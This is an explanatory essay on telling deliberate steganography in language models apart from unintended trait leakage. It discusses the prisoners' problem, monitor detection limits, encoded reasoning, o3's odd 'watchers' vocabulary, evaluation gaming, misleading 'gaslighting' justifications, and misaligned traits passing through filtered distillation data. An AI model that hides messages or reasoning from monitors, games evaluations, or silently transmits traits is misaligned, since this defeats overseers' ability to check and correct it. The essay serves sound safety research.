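# Deliberate steganography and incidental trait leakage in language models: how to tell them apart

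## What are steganography and trait leakage, and why are they confused?

Steganography is hiding a message in something that looks ordinary, so that the intended receiver can recover it and an observer does not notice it. People have done it with invisible ink and with love letters in which the first letters of the sentences spell out a secret. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could hide messages in the text it writes.

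Trait leakage can look much like steganography from the outside, but it is unintended. A model's dispositions, such as a favourite animal or a tendency to give harmful advice, carry over into the statistics of its output, and another model can acquire them from that output. In the best-known form, subliminal learning, the output has no meaningful connection to the trait and can be just a list of numbers.

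In both steganography and trait leakage, the carrier is the text or other output that contains the hidden signal, and the payload is what the signal delivers. The payload is a specific message in steganography and a disposition in trait leakage. How either payload fits into ordinary text depends on how a language model writes.

### How a language model writes and learns

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and most English words are a single token. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and these probabilities are called its distribution. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities,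 a step called sampling. It then adds the token to the text and computes a new distribution for the next one.

Sampling leaves room for a hidden signal. Suppose a sender and a receiver have agreed that "all" stands for 0 and "the" stands for 1. Either word reads naturally, so the sender can convey one bit without making a stranger suspicious. Some disposition of the model could also raise the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.46 without anyone intending to send a message. That shift would be undetectable in one sentence but might show up across several thousand.

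The probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers in the network that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion of them. An operator can change how a model behaves without changing its weights by writing a system prompt, a text that comes before the conversation and sets a role or tone. Users usually can't see this text, and it affects the model only during that conversation.

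Fine-tuning is more lasting, because it changes the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects prompts with suitable answers and adjusts the weights until the model finds those answers more probable. The quantity that the training tries to make small is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the answer's token number t, y₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before it, and θ stands for the weights. The sum runs over every token of the answer, including those that no human reader would think worth a second look.

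The answers can also come from another model. In distillation, one model (the teacher) writes the answers and another (the student) trains on them. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which keeps the prompts of an existing dataset and replaces the answers with the teacher's. Developers like distillation because it works. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) calls it "extremely effective" at improving small models and traces the idea to a 2015 paper by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Because of distillation, a great deal of text now passes from model to model, and people read little of it.

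Adjusting all the weights of a large model is expensive, so many developers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead. *LoRA* (2021) describes the method, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to each layer. If a layer's weights form a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA might instead train a 4,096 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,096 matrix, whose product has the full size but which contain only 65,536 numbers between them. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, LoRA reduced the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that ready-made LoRA modules for many models are now public. Two models fine-tuned with LoRA from the same original still share its frozen weights, which matters for trait leakage.

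The last term is written reasoning, or chain of thought. Researchers first found that a model did better on hard problems if the examples in its prompt spelled out intermediate steps, and developers now train models to write such steps by default. A monitor, meaning a person or model that checks outputs for hidden or harmful content, can read these steps as well as the answer, but the steps are also another place to hide information. In encoded reasoning, a model writes steps whose real content it can use but the monitor cannot read, so the model is both sender and receiver.

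### The prisoners' problem

The standard picture of steganography comes from a 1984 example by Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, and the warden lets them exchange letters only if he can read every one. Ordinary encryption would hide the plan but make it obvious that they have a secret, so they need to put it in letters that the warden can understand and will still pass on. Later writers call the sender Alice and the receiver Bob. With language models, the monitor takes the warden's place.

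*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) traces the puzzle to proposals for verifying a ban on nuclear tests, in which a host had to be able to decrypt each message and confirm that it contained only what both sides had agreed. In its simplest example, Alice has two secret keys that encrypt the same message into different ciphers. The host's key decrypts both ciphers to the same correct message, so the host finds nothing wrong. Bob knows both of Alice's keys. He encrypts the message again with each, sees which cipher matches the one that arrived, and so learns one extra bit. Alice sends that bit by choosing between two equivalent versions, as she could by choosing between "all" and "the", so Simmons concedes that, "technically speaking", nothing was hidden in the message.

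Simmons called this a subliminal channel because it operated in the open yet nobody could detect it. It is now easy to confuse the name with subliminal learning, a term coined some four decades later. Simmons's channel is entirely deliberate and uses keys that the two parties arranged in advance, while subliminal learning involves no such arrangement.

How well hidden must a message be? Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, answered by treating the warden's task as a statistical test. An innocent letter is a covertext and a letter with a hidden message is a stegotext. The warden knows how the whole scheme works except for the secret key that Alice and Bob share. He sees a letter and must decide which of two distributions it came from: P_C, the distribution of covertexts, or P_S, the distribution of stegotexts. Cachin measures the security of the scheme by the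 relative entropy between them, a standard measure of how far one distribution diverges from another:

D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σₓ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

The sum runs over all possible letters x. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are the same. A scheme is ε-secure if the divergence is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero. In a perfectly secure scheme, an innocent Alice and a plotting one are equally likely to write any given letter, so reading it doesn't help the warden tell which one wrote it.

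A small divergence protects the prisoners almost as well as none. A warden who never accuses an innocent Alice must miss at least a fraction 2^(−ε) of the letters with hidden messages, which is half of them at ε = 1 and 93 per cent at ε = 0.1. However, divergence adds up over independent letters, so the warden can detect more as the letters accumulate. In the earlier example, the nudge from 0.44 to 0.46 adds about 0.0012 bits each time the model makes that choice. After 5,000 such choices the total is nearly six bits, and the minimum fraction the warden must miss falls to about 2 per cent.

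All this assumes that the warden knows what innocent letters look like, and Cachin acknowledged this weakness. If innocent letters consisted of random bits, encrypting a message with a one-time pad (a random key as long as the message) would be perfect steganography, since the result is also random bits. But Cachin noted that "no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption". The proof is correct, but real letters are not random bits, so the warden would still catch the prisoners.

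The difficulty is worse with language models. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody has a trustworthy P_C for a model's written reasoning. Collecting innocent samples would require already knowing which samples are innocent, and normal reasoning varies a lot between models. Strange wording is not a reliable sign either, because hidden content can look normal and odd wording can be a harmless leftover of training. Anwar and colleagues therefore propose measuring what a text does for its suspected receiver, which they call the steganographic gap.

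### Leakage that nobody sends

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises the best-known example of trait leakage. Alex Cloud and colleagues prompted a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to favour a particular animal or tree, such as owls, and had it produce data consisting only of numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers, which contained no reference to the favourite. When asked, the student named the teacher's favourite over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

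The effect appears mainly when teacher and student are the same model, but it extends beyond number lists. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in eight new fine-tuning tasks, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) found that it can change the pictures an image generator makes.

Unlike Alice and Bob in the prison, the teacher and student share no key and have agreed on no code. The researchers prompted the teacher to like a particular animal and asked it for numbers. Learning to imitate those numbers changed the student's weights, and its answers about animals changed as a result, without the student decoding any message about owls.

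### Covert channels and side channels

Computer security has long had a pair of terms for a similar difference. The distinction goes back to *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which considers a customer who gives private data to somebody else's program and wants to be sure the program cannot pass the data on to its owner. Even without access to files and messages, the program can vary how much it computes and how much it uses the disk, and a second program on the same machine can read the pattern from the machine's changing performance. Lampson observed that a suitable code will get the data through, though perhaps slowly, as long as the effect is not zero. He called such a path a covert channel, meaning one not intended for information transfer at all. The program could also encode data in the bill for its services, but he counted the bill as a "legitimate" channel because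 the owner is supposed to receive it.

Lampson defined a covert channel by its medium, but later definitions also consider purpose. Yan's MIT lecture slides, *Covert and Side Channels* (2025), define a covert channel as intended communication between cooperating parties and a side channel as unintended communication. In both, the information travels through a medium that nobody designed to carry it. For example, the pizzas an office orders are a side channel, because someone who counts them can infer part of what is going on inside. The sound of a keyboard is another, because someone with a cheap microphone and a machine-learning model can work out what a person is typing.

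Yan gives another example of a side channel, a program that checks a 128-digit password one digit at a time and stops at the first mistake. The more correct digits a guess begins with, the longer the program takes to reject it. An attacker who can time the rejections precisely can therefore work out the digits in order in at most 1,280 attempts, whereas blind guessing could take 10¹²⁸. The programmer did not mean to send the attacker anything, but the victim of such an attack "inadvertently assumes the role of the sending process", according to *What is the difference between a covert channel and a side-channel?* (2015), a post from a cryptography group in Bristol.

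Steganography is a kind of covert channel. Trait leakage is closer to a side channel, because the teacher's disposition affects the numbers it generates much as the correct password affects how long a system takes to reject a wrong guess. But a side-channel attack involves an attacker who is trying to extract the information. A student can pick up the teacher's trait even if the developer training it wants only what the data openly contain.

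The medium also doesn't settle which kind of channel is at work. A computer may slow down because a program is signaling to an accomplice or because an honest program has a lot to do. In either case, an outsider may learn something about the program's data, and a graph of the machine's speed may not show whether anyone varied it on purpose. Text is ambiguous in the same way. The literature on subliminal learning adds to the confusion with terms such as "hidden signals" and "subliminally encode", which suggest that someone is hiding a message deliberately.

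People confuse steganography with trait leakage because the two look alike from the outside. In both cases, the text seems harmless and a monitor finds nothing in it, yet it affects another model.

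## What would make a hidden signal deliberate?

If steganography and trait leakage look the same from the outside, one natural way to separate them is to ask whether someone hid the signal deliberately. The answer can depend on what "deliberate" means, because the word has at least five senses and a signal may be deliberate in one but not another.

### Five senses of "deliberate"

If a signal is deliberate, the output may vary with the message the sender wants to convey. Alice writes "all" for 0 and "the" for 1, so a different message produces a different letter. In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) had language models try something similar. Each model answered an everyday question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast, while trying to encode a series of digits in the first letters of its sentences. Beginning every answer with "Certainly" doesn't show this kind of variation, because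 the word would appear whatever the message was. Variation alone is weak evidence of intent, though, because the sound of a keyboard also varies with the words typed, and the typist isn't trying to send anything to someone recording it.

The output may also take its form because of the effect it has on a receiver. A burglar alarm is loud so that people will hear it. A lawnmower may be just as loud, and the neighbours can infer from the noise that someone is cutting the grass, but it is loud because it has an engine.

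The sender and receiver of a deliberate signal may share a key or a convention. Simmons's prisoners had two keys, and Karpov gave the models a table that matched digits to letters, which the scoring program used to read their answers. The student in subliminal learning has no such table. It usually shares its starting weights with its teacher, and these work a little like a key, but nobody chose them to decode the teacher's numbers, and any two copies of a model share them.

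People who send messages usually have an aim in mind, and a model may represent an aim too. For example, a model might state in its reasoning that it will put a password in the first letters of its sentences so that another model can log in. A signal can also work without the sender representing any aim, as when a flower's colour attracts bees.

Finally, the sender may try to hide the fact that there is a message, as Alice does. A prisoner who sends a page of obvious cipher doesn't try to hide this, but meets every other condition: the page varies with the plan, exists for the accomplice's benefit, depends on a shared key and serves an aim the prisoner has in mind.

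### Signals and cues

Biologists have long had to explain communication between organisms that may have no intentions. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* gives Scott-Phillips's definition of a signal, adapted from one by Maynard Smith and Harper: an act or structure that affects the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of those effects, and works because the response to it also evolved. A push also makes another animal move, but it isn't a signal. The definition doesn't refer to the sender's mind or to information.

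A cue also carries information, but it exists for some other reason. *Honesty, reliability, and information content of floral signals* counts the colour and scent of most flowers as signals, because selection favoured flowers that pollinators could find. Pollinators may also find flowers by cues, which are traits that evolved for other purposes. The role of these traits in guiding pollinators is often a "by-product or epiphenomenon".

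The smell of fear shows how one might tell a cue from a deliberate signal. *Emotional expression in human odour* considers the possibility that the smell arises when microbes act on the breakdown products of stress hormones. If so, the smell would be a cue, because people would give it off only when they were afraid, at a strength that matched their fear, whether or not anyone else was present. Trait leakage is also a cue if a teacher model's numbers carry its preference whether or not a student ever trains on them.

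However, *The Indexical Voice* notes that a cue such as a loud voice, which may imply health or strength, can evolve into a signal if animals begin to display or exaggerate it. Training could similarly turn a model's by-products into signals. Suppose a developer repeatedly kept whichever teacher's data produced the best students. If a leaked habit happened to help the students, this process would favour teachers that leaked more of it, even though nobody had asked for the habit or noticed it.

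### Planned encoding, selected encoding and by-products

These distinctions suggest three classes of hidden signal. In planned encoding, the sender represents a message and an aim, and chooses its output to convey the message. In selected encoding, nobody planned the code, but training or feedback reinforced it because a receiver's use of it earned a reward. A by-product is a pattern that carries information but arose for some reason other than communication.

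Both planned and selected encoding occur because of their effect on a receiver, whereas a by-product does not. Planned encoding differs from selected encoding in that the sender represents the aim. The remaining conditions are less useful for sorting cases, because by-products can vary a great deal, as in the keyboard example, and a selected code can be very well hidden without anyone trying to hide it.

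Selected codes need their own category, separate from deliberate and accidental signals. A developer who classed them as accidental might expect them to be weak and haphazard, when training may have refined them over many thousands of steps. Classing them as deliberate might lead investigators to look for a plan that no one made. The three kinds of signal also need different remedies. Changing what training rewards can discourage a selected code, but it may do little against a model with its own reasons for sending messages, and it will not remove a by-product that never depended on the reward.

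### Can anyone test this without reading a model's mind?

One objection is that all this relies on intentions, which nobody can observe in a language model and which may not be well defined there. A model's weights contain no labelled goals, and its written reasoning may misdescribe what produced its answer. In Karpov's tests, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused to hide anything and then partly complied in 6 of 644 trials. This could be covert compliance or a habit that persisted despite the refusal. Some of it could be chance, since Karpov estimates that ordinary English matches any given digit about 6 per cent of the time.

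The objection weakens any method that depends on asking the model what it meant. But an experimenter can change the receiver or the incentive and see what happens to the signal without a theory of machine minds. Anwar and colleagues vary the receiver, comparing how much a text helps the suspected receiver with how much it helps a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. For instance, if a model's reasoning contained coded hints for passing difficult software tests, a receiver that could read the hints would pass more tests than the sentinel.

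That comparison shows which models can use a signal, but not why the signal is there. A student that shares its teacher's initialisation can learn something from the teacher's numbers that an unrelated model can't, even if nobody put it there deliberately. To find the cause, the experimenter also has to vary the teacher's incentive to send a signal.

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, though they studied what a model reasoned about, not hidden signals. They gave successive training versions of a model a set of questions. In one variant they told it that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and in the other that scoring below the threshold would. Reasoning about being evaluated increased significantly during training, but only when a high score would block deployment.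 The same method could show whether a hidden pattern depends on someone being rewarded for reading it.

The three classes lead to different expectations:

| What the experimenter changes | Planned encoding | Selected encoding | By-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The content to convey | The pattern changes with it | The pattern changes with it | The pattern follows the model's disposition or state, whatever message anyone wants to send |
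| The reward for the receiver's success during training | The pattern may appear anyway, if the sender has another reason | The pattern doesn't develop, or fades with more training | No direct effect |
| What the sender believes about its readers | The pattern can change at once | The pattern usually stays until retraining | The pattern stays, unless the belief also changes the model's disposition |

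The last row is the least reliable. Training could produce a code that appears only when the prompt mentions a monitor, and such a code would change with information about who is reading, much as a planned one would. Planned and selected encoding may therefore be hard to tell apart in practice, even when the signal clearly isn't a by-product.

### A network that hid photographs in maps

The clearest example of selected encoding comes from images. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained an image-translation system on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turned photographs into maps, and another, G, turned maps into photographs. Training pushed them to satisfy two conditions. The outputs had to look real to other networks that were learning to spot fakes, and an image had to survive the round trip. For a photograph x and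 a map y, the second condition meant making this quantity small:

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

The round trip exactly reproduced even a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map in between showed the roof as solid grey. One map can fit a vast number of photographs with different roof colours and tree positions, so the visible map could not have contained all this detail. When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas of the map that looked blank.

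The pattern was fragile. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstructed photograph almost as much as any noise could, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction. But the pattern varied with the photograph in an orderly way. In separate edits, the researchers added a tree to a field in two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees.

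Nobody planned this code, and there is no reason to think that F represented an aim. The pattern was there because G could use it and training rewarded the result. G adapted too. As training went on, the researchers could make G produce a photograph of their choice with smaller and smaller changes to a map. The biological definition requires this kind of adaptation, because the response must have evolved as well. If G had stayed fixed, F would have been exploiting a weakness in it, as in an adversarial attack, where someone makes tiny changes to an image to control a network's output.

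The code was also well hidden, because the fake-spotting networks penalised maps that didn't look like maps. Chu and colleagues suggested giving the maps a fourth image channel to carry the extra detail openly. They left the experiment for later, but it would be a good test of whether the code depends on the incentive. If it does, the faint pattern should shrink once there is an easier place to put the information.

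### The odd vocabulary of o3

The written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025, is harder to classify. That year, Schoen and colleagues published transcripts containing lines such as "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". Anwar and colleagues reproduce an example of this wording and say it is unclear whether it is benign or an attempt at encoded reasoning.

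Some of the odd wording consists of ordinary words whose meaning has shifted. Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined versions of the model from a stage of reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first but later became more common and referred more often to whoever or whatever might be checking or grading the model from outside the scenario. Spotting these terms took extensive manual review. Words such as "disclaim" and "illusions", by contrast, sometimes appear in reasoning that has degenerated.

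Concealment is only one possible cause of odd words in a model's chain of thought. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six, including deliberate obfuscation, a more efficient private language, natural drift, filler that helps the model get unstuck, and "spandrels", which are useless habits that training reinforced because they happened to accompany good reasoning. If the odd words belong to a working language, removing them should greatly reduce the model's performance, and their frequencies should roughly follow the statistical law that human vocabularies follow. Removing spandrels should make little or no difference to performance.

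A model may do worse in the removal test simply because it isn't used to working without the words it normally writes, as a researcher writing as Jozdien pointed out in reply to 1a3orn. Even a large drop in performance would show only that the words were useful, which is also true of shorthand that isn't meant to hide anything.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) supports a less sinister explanation. Its theory and experiments suggest that the language drift in current reasoning models arose from training on novel reasoning tasks with automatically checkable answers. Such training rewards correct answers and may do little to constrain the wording that leads to them.

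On this evidence, "watchers" is at most a mild form of selected encoding, with the model as its own receiver. It is hardly hidden, since "watchers" is a natural word for people who might be watching. The repeated "illusions" look more like a by-product. A case for planned encoding would need evidence that the vocabulary depends on the monitor, for example that it is stranger when the model believes someone is reading than when it believes nobody is.

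### Reasoning left over from training

In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph (2025) argues that much of what reasoning models write does not help them. Reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful attempt a little more likely, including text that did not contribute to the success. Some of that text was never useful, and some persists after it stops being useful, like a vestigial organ.

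Andy Arditi tested the idea on a model that approved or rejected loan applications. Training had rewarded the model for following a simple rule, such as approving only Canadians, and the model wrote reasoning that didn't mention the rule. Its recommendations matched the rule 99.5 per cent of the time. When Arditi forced it to answer immediately, they still matched 73.6 per cent of the time with the original instructions, and 81.3 per cent with instructions that asked only for a recommendation. Biddulph concluded that the reasoning was mostly vestigial and attributed the drop to the unfamiliar format.

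That may be right, but the drop is large for a task with only two possible answers, so some of the reasoning might have helped. Biddulph mentions in a footnote that a model could learn to write an indicator when an applicant is Canadian and then look at it before deciding. Such an indicator would be selected encoding, in text that otherwise looked useless. One could check by swapping the model's reasoning about a Canadian applicant with its reasoning about an American one and seeing whether the decisions changed.

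Vestigial text is easy to mistake for selected encoding because training reinforced both. A selected code was reinforced because a receiver's use of it led to reward, whereas vestigial text was only present when the reward was given. A length penalty might separate them, because it would tend to remove useless text but leave a useful code in place. Biddulph agrees that such a penalty would probably remove vestigial reasoning, but advises against it because it would also encourage models to pack more reasoning into fewer tokens, perhaps by steganography.

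### A model that knows it leaks

Suppose a model that likes owls has read about subliminal learning. A developer asks it for number sequences to train another copy of the same model. The first model works out that the copy will probably come to like owls too, and it writes the numbers without telling the developer.

The model can foresee that its numbers will leak a trait without intending them to. Similarly, a typist who knows that the person next door has a microphone, and keeps typing, isn't trying to send a message. The leak is a by-product if the model would have written the same numbers for a developer who planned to delete them. It is deliberate if the model had two ways of producing the numbers and chose one because it would leak more, even if each number looks like one it might have written anyway. The subliminal learning experiments don't fit this distinction quite as neatly, because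 the prompt that gave the teacher its favourite animal also told it to imbue its answers with its love for that animal.

If a model knows about a leak and doesn't report it, its silence doesn't turn the numbers into a message. Whether the model should have warned the developer is a separate question. A developer might reasonably want models to report leaks they know about, and might regard silence as a serious fault.

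### Ciphers, dog-whistles and gaslighting

Researchers sometimes describe any reasoning that gets past a monitor as steganographic. Karpov objects and reserves the term for cases where "the act of hiding is itself hidden". This definition excludes three other patterns.

In ciphered reasoning, a model uses legible symbols with a shifted meaning, and a monitor can discover the shift by asking the model about the symbols. O3's use of "watchers" in its reasoning is close to this. Reasoning in an obvious cipher also fails Karpov's test, as the prisoner's page of cipher does.

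Dog-whistling uses readable text to convey an attitude. Karpov's example is a model that learned to write about English loan applicants in a more negative or questioning way. Anyone who compares enough applications can see the slant without a codebook. The slant could still belong to any of the three classes. A model might adopt it as a strategy, training might reinforce it because it swayed a later decision, or it might reflect a prejudice.

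Karpov uses the term "gaslighting" for misleading justifications that contain no hidden information. For example, a model might avoid writing a software test by inventing reasons why nobody should write it. The monitor can read every word and still come to the wrong conclusion.

Steganographic reasoning would require much more of a model. It would have to solve a secret problem while writing about something else, hide the intermediate steps in that text, and read them back as it went along. Rewording the text might destroy the hidden reasoning, because the reasoning would depend on the particular words. The particular symbols don't matter in filler such as a row of dots, which can give a model more room to compute without meaning anything. Gaslighting would survive a paraphrase, which would repeat the same bad reasons in different words. It contains no hidden code, so a monitor who suspects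 it should check whether the reasons are true.

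## How does a trait pass through unrelated data, and does the teacher send it on purpose?

Subliminal learning looks like a by-product because the teacher seems only to write numbers, although the usual prompt in these experiments includes an instruction that could be read as an order to send a message. Whether that instruction matters depends on how the trait enters the numbers and how the student learns it from them, which researchers have debated since 2025.

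### The owl experiment

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave the teacher model a preference for owls, either with a system prompt or by fine-tuning. The teacher then continued short lists of numbers, and a filter discarded every reply that broke a strict format, leaving only lists such as "285, 574, 384". They trained the student, a fresh copy of the original model, on these lists without the owl prompt.

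The researchers compared the student with the original model and with a second student trained on numbers from a model with no owl prompt. The second comparison matters more, because fine-tuning on any numbers can change what a model says about animals. The figures Nature Asia reports, over 60 per cent against 12 per cent, come from this second comparison.

Harmful traits passed in the same way. A misaligned teacher, one with a general tendency to give harmful answers, wrote numbers, and the researchers removed any with bad associations, such as 666. The student trained on the rest still became misaligned. In another test, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions whose reasoning looked harmless. Students trained on these also became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. Traits also passed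 through code.

The traits do not seem to pass through hints that the filter missed. Cloud and colleagues read many of the examples and found no sign of the traits. AI classifiers could not reliably find any either, nor could a model that saw the examples in its prompt instead of training on them. The best evidence is that numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, passed the trait to another GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model. A readable hint about owls should have worked on both. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights.

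### Why a small step cannot lead away from the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the data are about.

Call the starting weights w₀. The teacher has weights w₀ + d, where d is the small shift that gave it the trait. Let f(w) be the outputs on the training inputs, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. To a first approximation, the teacher's outputs are

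f(w₀ + d) ≈ f(w₀) + J d

The student starts at w₀ and trains to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With a step size of η, gradient descent changes its weights by

Δw = η Jᵀ [f(w₀ + d) − f(w₀)] ≈ η JᵀJ d

The inner product of this step with the teacher's shift shows whether the two point in broadly the same direction:

d · Δw ≈ η dᵀJᵀJ d = η ‖J d‖²

A squared length is never negative, so the student's step cannot move it away from the teacher. The inner product is zero only if J d is zero, meaning the teacher's shift has no effect on these outputs. If a teacher's love of owls left the probability of every number unchanged, it could not pass to the student through numbers.

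The argument relies on the shared start to ensure that the whole difference between the two models' outputs comes from d, and that the same J translates weights into outputs and back. If the student starts somewhere else, most of the difference in outputs is unrelated to the trait, and the student's own J turns that difference into some other change.

Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at zero, and its output is x₁w₁ + x₂w₂. The teacher's shift is (1, 0). The only training input is (1, 2), so J is also (1, 2) and J d is 1. With a step size of 0.1, the student moves by (0.1, 0.2). Its first weight has moved towards the teacher's, and the inner product of the two shifts is 0.1, as the formula predicts. But its second weight has moved twice as far as its first, although the teacher's second weight never changed.

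This collateral change can be larger than the trait. If training continues until the student's output matches the teacher's, the student ends at (0.2, 0.4). Suppose the input (1, 0) stands for a question about owls. The teacher's output on it rose by 1 and the student's by 0.2. On an unrelated question, (0, 1), the teacher's output didn't change, but the student's rose by 0.4. On (1, −1), the teacher's rose by 1 and the student's fell by 0.2. So the student can move towards the teacher overall and still move the wrong way on a particular question. Training the student this way can't weaken the trait itself if the teacher acquired it through a small training step on that trait, because d then points in the direction that strengthens the trait fastest.

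Training on more varied data reduces the collateral change. If the student also had to match the teacher on the input (2, −1), only the teacher's own weights, (1, 0), would fit both inputs.

Traits can also pass through unrelated data in neural networks that are not language models. Cloud and colleagues trained a small teacher network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it some extra outputs that had no meaning. They then trained a student with the same initialisation only to match those extra outputs, using images that were not digits. The student still learned to recognise digits. With three extra outputs, it identified over half of the digits correctly, compared with a tenth for guessing.

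However, the theorem doesn't quite cover the owl experiment. A teacher that loves owls because of its system prompt has the same weights as the student before training, so there is no shift d for the student to follow. Something else has to explain how the prompted preference ends up in the student's weights.

### Which tokens carry the trait?

Amir Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the trait passes through entangled tokens. A language model has far more tokens than internal dimensions to represent them, so it cannot make one token more likely without affecting others. In their example, which Amjith and colleagues summarise, raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087", and a prompt about 087 can make the model favour owls. A teacher that favours owls would then write 087 slightly too often, and a student that learned to do the same would also come to favour owls.

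Simon Schrodi and colleagues trained students only on tokens that were not entangled, and the trait still passed, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). Schrodi's group traced the signal instead to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different favourites would write different numbers. Everywhere else, a teacher that favours owls and one that favours cats would write the same thing, so the student cannot learn which of them it is copying. Hiding the divergence tokens from the student during training removed most of the transfer.

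Entanglement plays a part in transfer, but it seems to be a minor one. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that entanglement helped a preference for a particular digit pass through number lists but was not the main cause. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) tried to predict which preferences would pass between teachers and students built on Qwen2.5. A score that combined entanglement with the teacher's shift in number probabilities correlated with actual transfer at 0.28 for colours and less than 0.1 for cities, animals and trees. A score based on the teacher's internal activity correlated much more strongly, at 0.80 for colours and between 0.35 and 0.48 for the rest.

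Divergence tokens better indicate where the signal is, but they don't explain why learning a few unusual numbers would make a model prefer owls.

### Learning a steering vector from numbers

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to these activations to shift the model's behaviour, for instance to make it favour cats. Blank and colleagues argue that a system prompt such as "You love cats" affects the teacher much as a steering vector would, and that a student trained on numbers the teacher generates learns a similar vector.

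They calculated the teacher's vector by running the original model on number prompts x, once with the cat prompt and once with a neutral one, and averaging the difference in activations h:

v_teacher = average over x of [h(cat prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

The student's vector was the average difference between the trained student's activations and the original model's when both were given the neutral prompt. During training, the student's vector came to point in nearly the same direction as the teacher's, which did not happen with students trained on neutral numbers.

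Blank and colleagues then intervened on both models. When they kept the cat prompt but removed the vector from the teacher's activations, the teacher's numbers passed on almost nothing. When they removed the prompt and added the vector, the numbers passed on the preference. Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed more than half of its new preference for cats, but not all of it, so they don't claim that steering vectors explain the whole effect.

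On this account, meaningless data can carry a trait because adding a vector makes words about cats more likely and also shifts the probabilities of numbers in ways that depend on incidental details of the particular model. A filter removes the words but not the shifts. Learning the vector helps the student predict the numbers, and it also makes the student more likely to produce words about cats. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) similarly describes the process as a drift that builds up because the teacher's samples are slightly biased.

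This also explains why students based on other models don't pick up the trait. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on numbers from a cat-loving teacher based on the same model, it named cats 67.7 per cent of the time, up from 2.0 per cent. When four other sizes of Qwen2.5 trained on the same numbers, their rates changed by −3.7 to +0.7 percentage points. The account also predicts which traits will pass. Steering could not make Qwen2.5 prefer raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of these preferences passed through numbers. More elaborate traits sometimes passed. For example, a student trained on numbers from a haiku-loving teacher answered a request to talk about a river with a haiku.

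Amjith and colleagues found something similar in a model that handles both text and images. They averaged the student's change in activations over text and added this average to the original model's activations at every position. This shifted the model's representations of images towards the trait about twice as far as training had.

### Noise and a disagreement about prompts

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) tests whether the teacher's numbers reflect real associations, such as choosing nines because cats have nine lives, or accidents of its weights. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If real associations carried the trait, the noise should have obscured them and weakened the transfer. Instead, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma, a small Google model, and 1.3 times as strong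 in Llama, averaged over ten random seeds.

The result supports the idea that accidents carry the trait, but noise may instead have made the student easier to influence without making the teacher leak more. The experiment used the same noisy copy for both roles, so it does not distinguish between these explanations. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that they tried only one version of the test and have not shown that noise drives the effect in ordinary models.

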